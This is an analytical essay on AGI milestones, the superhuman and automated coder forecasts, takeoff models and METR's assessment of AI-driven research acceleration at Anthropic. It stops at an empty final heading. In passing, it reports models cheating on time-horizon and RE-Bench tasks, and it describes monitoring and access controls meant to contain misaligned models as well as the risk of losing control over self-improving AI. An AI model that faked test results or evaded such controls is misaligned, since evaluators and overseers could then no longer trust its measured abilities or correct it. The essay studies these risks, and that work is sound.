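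The framework resolves some questions that the levels left open, but it also changes the standard. Its profiles require a system to score above the median on all ten faculties, whereas the levels require "most" tasks. This makes the milestone clearer, but systems will probably reach it later, and it is more sensitive to noise in the scores. A system with an independent 90% chance of scoring above the median on each faculty would pass all ten only about 35% of the time.

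Burnell and colleagues also propose a different comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whether or not they have any particular skill. Suppose that five people in a sample of 1,000 are research mathematicians, and a system does better than everyone except those five on a test of mathematical reasoning. The system is above the 99th percentile of the sample, but compared with mathematicians it is not even competent. An organisation that reads "99th percentile" in a future Google DeepMind report should therefore check which group the figure refers to before treating the system as virtuoso AGI.

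Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, and accept that its measured intelligence will then depend on its harness, the software around the model. They leave out what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, although they consider this critical for safe deployment. Their list of social skills includes deception and persuasion, but a high score, like passing a Turing test, would show only that a system can mislead people.

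### A level as the target of a safety plan

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) planned for virtuoso AGI, under its new name, because they wanted a concrete picture of what they were defending against and could already identify several types of severe risk at that level. The plan concentrates on misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and on misalignment. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

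Shah and colleagues say that different harms depend on different abilities, so it is impossible to name one level at which they will all appear. Their plan therefore does not make safety measures depend on a system reaching the virtuoso level. For misuse, Google DeepMind tests each model for specific dangerous abilities and adds protections if it finds them. Staff set a threshold for each ability, link it to a test score, and use forecasts of when a model will reach it to prepare in time. A model that could help attack a power grid would need these protections even if it were poor at other tasks, such as writing essays.

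To address misalignment, researchers try to train the model to pursue the intended goals, and add monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. As models improve, the argument for why they are safe changes. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought a developer could still argue that a model was unable to cause severe harm even if it tried. They warned that this might soon stop being true, after which the developer would need a different argument, such as that it would notice and stop harmful behaviour. This change depends on evidence about the harm a model could do, not directly on its percentile on ordinary tasks.

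In effect, the virtuoso level is the capability that this plan's safety measures must be able to handle, and work on them starts long before AI reaches that level. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they gave priority to measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods, which shortens the time needed to respond.

A safety organisation could use the level in the same way, by asking which of its projects would still be useful if a system equalled the top 1% of professionals at most desk work, and dropping the rest. It would not have to settle whether such a system exists.

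The arrival of virtuoso AGI would still matter for one decision. Google DeepMind's plan largely stops at that level, so the company would need a new plan for anything more capable. It would have to start writing one well before virtuoso AGI arrives, since Shah and colleagues think that AI could speed up its own development and leave very little time to react. They assume that abilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them, but they do not assume that this growth will be slow in calendar time.

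### Verdict on competent, expert and virtuoso AGI

None of the three levels passes the test of agreement, because there is no benchmark and no independent judge. Higher percentiles are also harder to measure. Testers would need hundreds of tax lawyers to find the 99th percentile, far more than for the 50th, because only about one lawyer in a hundred scores above the 99th. They would then have to repeat this for every other skill on the list.

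The levels differ much more in their link to risk. Suppose an organisation puts the chance of danger within three years at 20%, and makes these guesses about whether AI will have reached each level by its next annual review:

| Level | Chance it has been reached, if danger is near | Chance it has been reached, if not | Chance of danger if reached | Chance of danger if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
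| Competent | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |
| Expert | 70% | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| Virtuoso | 35% | 5% | 64% | 15% |

The guesses are invented, but the pattern follows from the order of the levels, because AI reaches a harder milestone in fewer of the scenarios where it is harmless.

Competent AGI would probably come early enough to leave time for a change of strategy. It also best matches what most people have meant by AGI, and Morris and colleagues thought it might set off rapid social change. But half of all skilled adults already perform at this level or above, and few of them could endanger the world. The level is best used to start a review of strategy, and an organisation that has not yet held one has no reason to wait for experts to agree that a system has reached Competent AGI.

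Expert AGI is the most promising of the three as a signal to change plans. A system better than 90% of professionals at most cognitive tasks could probably do much of the work of AI research, so reaching this level would be some evidence of danger. Whether it leaves enough time depends on how quickly the virtuoso level follows, which nobody knows. If the gap were 18 months and the danger came at the end of it, the organisation in the earlier examples would be ready only if it accepted on the first day that Expert AGI had been reached. It should therefore write its own short list of tasks and pass mark now, and arrange for outsiders to run the tests.

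Virtuoso AGI is the level most closely linked to risk, but it is also the worst timed as a trigger. Morris and colleagues expect the gravest dangers to emerge at about this level, so it would give no lead time, and agents have already caused some of the problems that the researchers expected only there. An organisation can use Virtuoso AGI as Google DeepMind does, to decide what capabilities its safety work must handle, but should not wait for it before changing strategy.

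## The superhuman coder and automated coder milestones

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI depend on how well a system performs across most cognitive tasks. *AI 2027* uses narrower milestones because it predicts that AI will have its largest early effect by speeding up AI research. These milestones mark when AI can take over the programming at the company that builds it.

### From 30 times the engineers to a company's preference

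*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) defined a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Under this definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include programming experiments in any field the company's researchers work in, but not thinking of experiments or deciding which to run first.

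At a company with 200 research engineers, this means 6,000 agents. Each works 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so together they do the work of 180,000 such engineers.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, switched to an easier milestone, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it more exactly as the point at which a company with only AI coders, running on 5% of its computing power, would progress as fast as one with only human coders and no AI. Under this definition, the agents at the company above would have to match 200 engineers instead of 180,000.

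The group explained the change only briefly, saying that the automated coder was a more appropriate milestone and demanded less efficiency. The change makes sense if the aim is to mark when AI research starts to speed up, since a company would notice the effect of replacing its engineers long before it had the equivalent of 180,000 of them.

### Two ways to forecast the superhuman coder

The first method in the 2025 forecast extends a trend measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the longest time horizon at an 80%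 success rate was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

The forecasters also had to guess how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland's median estimate was ten years on METR's tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, these would take about 73 months, so the horizon would reach ten years in spring 2031. Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, which takes ten doublings and moves the date up to the end of 2028.

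Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, Lifland's 16 doublings would take about 37 months instead of 73. The model added some months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. It also assumed that AI would speed up the research along the way, which had a large effect. According to the AI Futures Project, the full model with Lifland's median inputs gave September 2028 for steady growth and January 2027 for superexponential growth.

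The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people have worked on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. A fitted S-shaped curve predicted saturation in 2026. They expected agents at that level to still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They therefore listed the remaining gaps between the benchmark and a superhuman coder and estimated how long each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

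### FutureSearch's longer estimates

Professional forecasters from a group called FutureSearch made their own estimates of the gaps. The medians, in months, were these:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
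| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. These sums of medians only roughly approximate the total, which the model shortens because AI helps with the research. FutureSearch was more optimistic than either author about long tasks. Almost all of its extra time comes from large codebases, work without clear feedback, cost and speed, and unknown problems. So the forecasters disagreed mainly about how much harder real engineering is than a tidy test of the same length.

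Lifland and Jurkovic had some evidence for their shorter figures. They based the feedback estimate on how much worse models did on RE-Bench when they could no longer submit several attempts and keep the best. They expected specialisation to be quick because fine-tuning a model for a particular use rarely takes long. They admitted they had estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than those for time horizon and cost. FutureSearch's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2033, against 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

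The same worry applies to the first method, because METR's tasks are also cleaner than a working engineer's. The forecast allows for this difference. Lifland thought an AI would need a horizon of six months on real work, measured against the best people with strong incentives, and that this corresponded to ten years on METR's scale. But his 80% range for the METR figure ran from one month to 1,200 years. The horizon would have to double almost 14 times to get from the low end to the high end, which would take more than five years at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. Defenders of the forecast concede that the allowance may be too small.

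### titotal's critique

A blogger who writes as titotal reviewed the forecast's code in 2025 and objected most strongly to the superexponential option. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever length a superhuman coder needs. The forecast also barely depends on how good AI is today, so its conclusion is mostly built into its assumptions. If the best model in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, the forecast date for meeting Lifland's ten-year requirement would have been less than four months later.

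titotal also argued that the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve was a guess, that the benchmark forecast was inconsistent with the time horizon forecast, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not represent what their model usually produced. The authors agreed about the graph and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They defended guessing the ceiling as better than fitting no curve, but accepted that it might be best to leave RE-Bench out.

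They kept the superexponential option. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, argues that if AI will one day outperform people at coding tasks of any length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. This is a good argument that growth must eventually become superexponential, but it gives little reason to think that this had begun by 2025, which the forecast depended on.

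Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which moved his two medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December the authors disclosed another bug, which had made the second method's median about nine months too early. If AI currently makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the model should have used a factor of 1.87 halfway there, but the code used 3.06.

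### What changed in December 2025

The new model still relied on METR's time horizon, but treated the years before the milestone more cautiously. With Lifland's median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old time horizon model with superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project divided the difference roughly as follows:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, in which each improvement in software is harder to find than the last.
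- About one year came from slower expected growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, as well as the labour.
- About one year came from other revised inputs, mostly concerning time horizons.

The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the trend. Assuming steady doubling, with nothing else changed, delayed the automated coder in Kokotajlo's version of the model by five years, to 2034. With steady doubling every four months, the pace of the most recent AI models, the date was 2030.

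### How the forecasts have moved

These are the two forecasters' median dates, after adjusting for whatever they thought the models had missed:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The move to later dates in 2025 was larger than it looks, because the milestone had become easier in the meantime.

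In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July they put it at about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become slightly earlier. They had added two methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one based on revenue, and were encouraged that all three methods gave similar answers. Kokotajlo noted that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the automated coder in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the group, gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

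The largest jump came in November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes Lifland saying that his median for a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and design experiments, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Everyone in the group now expected that milestone in 2027. The December model requires such a researcher to qualify as an automated coder, so they must expect the automated coder by then too. thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

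Within 19 months, the same people moved their dates back by nearly two years and forward again by more than that. An organisation could reasonably treat the latest shift as new information, but cancelling a scholarship programme each time the median moves would be unwise.

### A choice no company will face

Suppose a company's engineers would complete 100 projects a year without AI, its agents would complete 110 on their own, and the two together complete 300. The company has an automated coder, because it would rather lose the engineers than the agents. But without the engineers it would complete 190 fewer projects, almost two thirds of its output. It has no reason to lose either group, so outsiders watching for mass layoffs would not see any.

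Asking the company's managers would not help much, because the question is hypothetical, they might be about to sell shares, and they might honestly disagree with each other. Engineers who have worked with AI for two years may also have become slower without it, so the company might prefer the agents partly because its staff are out of practice.

A company could settle the matter by giving some real projects to agents alone and similar ones to engineers without AI for a few months, then comparing the results. This would be expensive, because the engineers in the trial would get far less done than usual, and no company is known to have tried it on the scale needed. An outage of the AI system would show how much the engineers need it, but wouldn't test how well the agents work alone.

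The older definition avoids the hypothetical choice, since an evaluator could in principle count agents and time them. However, the evaluator would need to know how many agents 5% of the company's computing power could run, and companies have commercial reasons to keep that number secret.

### Code shares and time horizons

Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect measures. The simplest is the share of a company's new code that AI writes. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. But this share is a poor measure of how close the company is to an automated coder. If engineers keep writing 100,000 lines a month while AI adds 400,000 lines of tests and small tools, AI's share is 80% and no engineer has become replaceable. AI could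 even write every line while engineers decided what to build, divided the work into pieces and rejected the bad ones. The share also has little room to rise as it approaches 100%, so it stops tracking improvement at the stage when an organisation would most want to measure it.

Time horizons are measured outside the companies, which makes them harder for a developer to manipulate, but they have become less informative as models have improved. In May 2026 METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The following month, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. That gap is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Lifland and Jurkovic had a smaller version of the same problem in 2025, when they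 excluded one RE-Bench task because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

Counting cheating as failure could understate a model's ability, because a model that looks for shortcuts when a test allows them might do the work properly under supervision. But the error could be larger if cheating counts as success, since faking test results does not produce working software.

Kokotajlo lists further weaknesses. METR seems to have timed more skilled people on its longer tasks than on its shorter ones. Because of how the curve is fitted, a model that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time, and he worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. Nobody could then tell steady growth from the sudden rise his theory predicts. Even a perfect measurement would not settle which horizon corresponds to an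 automated coder, and Lifland and colleagues are not sure that any finite one does.

### Speedups and revenue

For this reason the AI Futures Project now prefers to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast as without AI. In the group's simple model, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder, which Kokotajlo puts at 20. He estimates that the uplift in August 2026 was 2 and that the doubling time is five months. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

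The difficulty is finding out what the uplift is now. AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, and an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 that averaged 4. Keeping Kokotajlo's other figures, the date depends on the starting value as follows:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR study, low end | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR study, high end | Spring 2029 |
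| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Staff surveys are probably too high, since an earlier METR study found that people consistently overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo argues that a constant exaggeration would not hide the trend, and the speedup reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a different kind of average, so part of the rise may come from the change of method.

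Revenue is easier to observe. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But revenue depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company reserves for customers, as well as on capability. Using it as a measure still requires guessing how much a company with an automated coder would earn, and a company that kept its best coding system for its own use might earn nothing from it.

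### What inspectors found at Anthropic

METR has come closer than any other outsider to seeing the relevant evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to unreleased models' test results, data on computing power, and interviews with researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

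The visit revealed much that the public had not known. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration came from unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October. Anthropic had published a 1.7-times speedup with one of its models, and METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure is read as coding uplift, Anthropic would be less than one doubling away from Kokotajlo's threshold of 20. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous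 contributions would soon matter more. This suggests that Anthropic didn't yet have a superhuman AI researcher. It is less clear whether the company had an automated coder, which only has to do the programming.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone worried about AI risk, and it will grow stronger as AI companies approach the milestone.

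METR remained uncertain even after months of inside access. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If expert inspectors with that much access can say only that this is plausible, outsiders are unlikely to recognise an automated coder as soon as one exists.

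### Verdict on the first test

Both milestones fail the test of agreement for an organisation that has only public information. The superhuman coder has numerical conditions, but they depend on figures that companies keep secret. The automated coder is easier to explain but harder to check, because it rests on a comparison that no company has a reason to make. Neither milestone has a judge or written rules for settling disputes, so both are worse in this respect than Metaculus's harder question, although they describe a more specific ability.

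An evaluator with inside access could judge whether a company has reached the automated coder milestone. A safety organisation could ask METR, or whoever next inspects an AI company, to say in every report whether the company's agents, using 5% of its computing power, could have done the last quarter's programming at least as fast as its engineers could have without AI. The evaluator would answer "no", "possibly" or "probably". Anthropic removed much of the evidence but let METR publish its main conclusions freely, so a one-word answer would probably not be redacted. The organisation would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and it would learn nothing about companies that refuse to let an evaluator in.

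## How soon danger would follow automated coding

The coder milestones matter to a safety organisation because an AI system that writes all of a company's software might speed up AI research so much that new models arrive faster than people can make them safe. Writing the software does not in itself make the system dangerous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems that could fully build their own successors. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey of 25 AI experts in which 20 rated the automation of AI research a severe and urgent risk. All but two thought it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

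### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long three further steps would take. The first step leads to a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best person at the company. The second leads to a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than that person, and the third leads to artificial superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

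For each step, they guess how long people would need without AI's help and with no extra computing power for training. They then apply a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of unaided progress that a company using AI makes in one week. The multiplier covers only software progress, meaning better algorithms and data.

| Stage reached | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next stage | Months needed with AI | Median date |
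|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

The second step, which would take people 19 years, shows why the times are so short. At 25 times their pace it would take nine months, and at 250 times less than one month. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, so it takes between three and four months. The median times for the individual steps add up to less than the 13 months between the first and last dates because some of the simulated steps take much longer than the median.

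The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters, who also expected the coder to arrive later, gave median estimates of about seven months for the first step and a year for the second. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

That month the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a single model that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. The model puts the coder at a later date and has a separate stage, between automated coding and the intelligence explosion, in which AI learns research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The later date gives an organisation more time before the coder arrives, but not necessarily more time afterwards.

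The new model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### The limit set by computing power

Sceptics object that coding is only part of AI research. Suppose one round of research takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 writing code and 60 running experiments, discussing the results and planning the next round. If coding becomes instantaneous, the round still takes 60 days, so research goes only 1.67 times as fast (100 ÷ 60). With a coder 30 times as fast as people, research already goes 1.63 times as fast, so speeding up coding further hardly matters. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

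The limit is hard to escape because experiments need computing power. AI might shorten the discussions too, but the chips needed for experiments are already in use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. If AI coders prepared ten times as many experiments, most of them would have to wait for chips.

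Nobody knows how tight this limit is. Cunningham and colleagues say that one attempt to measure how far extra labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could measure this by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive.

### Better experiments instead of more of them

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes researchers will keep running the same experiments. If AI coders helped the company learn three times as much from each 60-day round, research would go five times as fast as it did before coding was automated, even if each round still took 60 days. More efficient algorithms would also free some of the chips. If the computers run for 40 of the 60 days and better code cuts that to 20, the round takes 40 days and research goes 2.5 times as fast as before automation.

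They build up their own multiplier of 5 from these guesses:

- Concentrating chips on the most valuable project gives a factor of 1.5 to 3. A team that normally has a fifth of the company's chips would gain little from having them all today, because they would stand idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could go about five times as fast.
- Smaller experiments give a factor of 1.2 to 2.
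- Catching bugs before a run, and stopping failed runs early, gives another 1.2 to 2.
- More elaborate experiments, which test several things at once, give 1.1 to 1.5.
- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1.

Together these come to about 5.8, which they round down to 5. Extending the method to the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417, which they found implausibly high. They used 25 instead, relying mostly on small surveys. One survey asked six AI safety researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and another asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster a company made up of its best researchers would be. They acknowledge that the implausible result is a reason to think 5 may also be too high.

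The reply is also more convincing for an AI researcher than for a coder, because a system that can only code leaves people to decide which experiments are worth running. The coder's true multiplier therefore probably lies between the 1.67 of the example and 5, and the fast account depends mostly on how soon a coder becomes a researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a researcher, or very nearly one, a 55% chance that it will lack skills that new training environments could teach, and a 30% chance that it will have a gap that only new scientific ideas can close.

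Automating research could bring a much larger gain than automating coding. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with an AI as good as these researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

Even then, progress would keep accelerating only if AI got better at finding new ideas faster than those ideas became harder to find. Forecasters measure this with r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of total research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last. Davidson's estimate was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland use about 4. They think his measure misses much of the progress because it mainly counts how much less compute new algorithms need to reach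 old levels of performance. Old algorithms might never have reached today's abilities with any amount of compute. This is plausible, but it makes r very hard to measure.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly. They asked under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Using the best figures they could find, they calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

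They estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what 16 successive gains of 9% would produce. Gains of 15% would have made them more than nine times as productive.

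The fourfold figure is probably exaggerated. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain was about 4% per point, much further below the threshold. But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase, and the economists think the gain per point has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

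In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam was more sceptical. He calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the 9% estimate implies less than twice as strong. Different assumptions about productivity could explain much of this disagreement. In the economists' model, Naam's range corresponds to AI making engineers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is at least as believable as four times.

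According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The first point agrees with OpenAI's figures on how often its agents needed human help, but the second soon looked weaker.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the company as a whole. Anthropic also said at the time that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

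METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is fairly close to this, though it seems to contradict it. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. If that is right, and the old pace is set at 1 and the new one at 2, progress without AI would have gone at about 1.2, so AI had not quite doubled the pace.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees for the assessment. According to The Indian Express, progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup.

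Lorica notes that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive, according to Infobae. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

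Some people who follow the subject closely still found the result striking. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the report showed that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a response reprinted by ETV Bharat, said METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but thought that development could by default accelerate further.

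In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that software accounts for about half of AI progress, so a superhuman coder that made software progress 5 times as fast would make overall progress about 3 times as fast. The part of METR's estimate attributed to AI puts Anthropic at about 1.8 times. If that is right, the company already has a good part of the speed-up expected from a superhuman coder, while people still direct the research.

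An automated coder would not necessarily make AI self-improvement self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without becoming self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. The shift to self-amplifying progress need not happen at any particular level of ability, so it might not coincide with the arrival of an automated coder.

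The acceleration may also be limited to a few kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that most other work requires. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a business strategy is wise. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* similarly argues that a shortage of data could slow progress toward superintelligence. But narrow progress could be dangerous too, since it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer network has succeeded.

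### Lead time on the fast and slow accounts

If the takeoff forecast is right, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder by about 13 months, and the point of no return may come sooner. The organisation in the earlier examples needs 18 months to respond, so it would be at least five months late even if everyone recognised the coder on the first day, and 11 months late if experts argued for six months. A long argument is likely because AI research will probably be automated gradually and almost entirely behind closed doors, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts.

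In the slow account, an automated coder makes research only 1.67 times as fast, so the four years that people would need to build a superhuman AI researcher shrink to about 29 months. The organisation would be ready before then, even after six months of argument, and superintelligence would take longer still. The four-year estimate is for a fixed amount of computing power, so adding more would shorten these times.

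The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so it should arrive earlier and leave more time before danger follows, though nobody knows how much more. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On that forecast, the gap after the automated coder is unlikely to be long.

Noahpinion doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters in practice, because slowing AI progress by half might only postpone an explosion from 2028 to 2030. But the organisation needs 18 months to prepare its new plan, so a two-year delay could decide whether the plan is ready in time.

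### Verdict on the second and third tests

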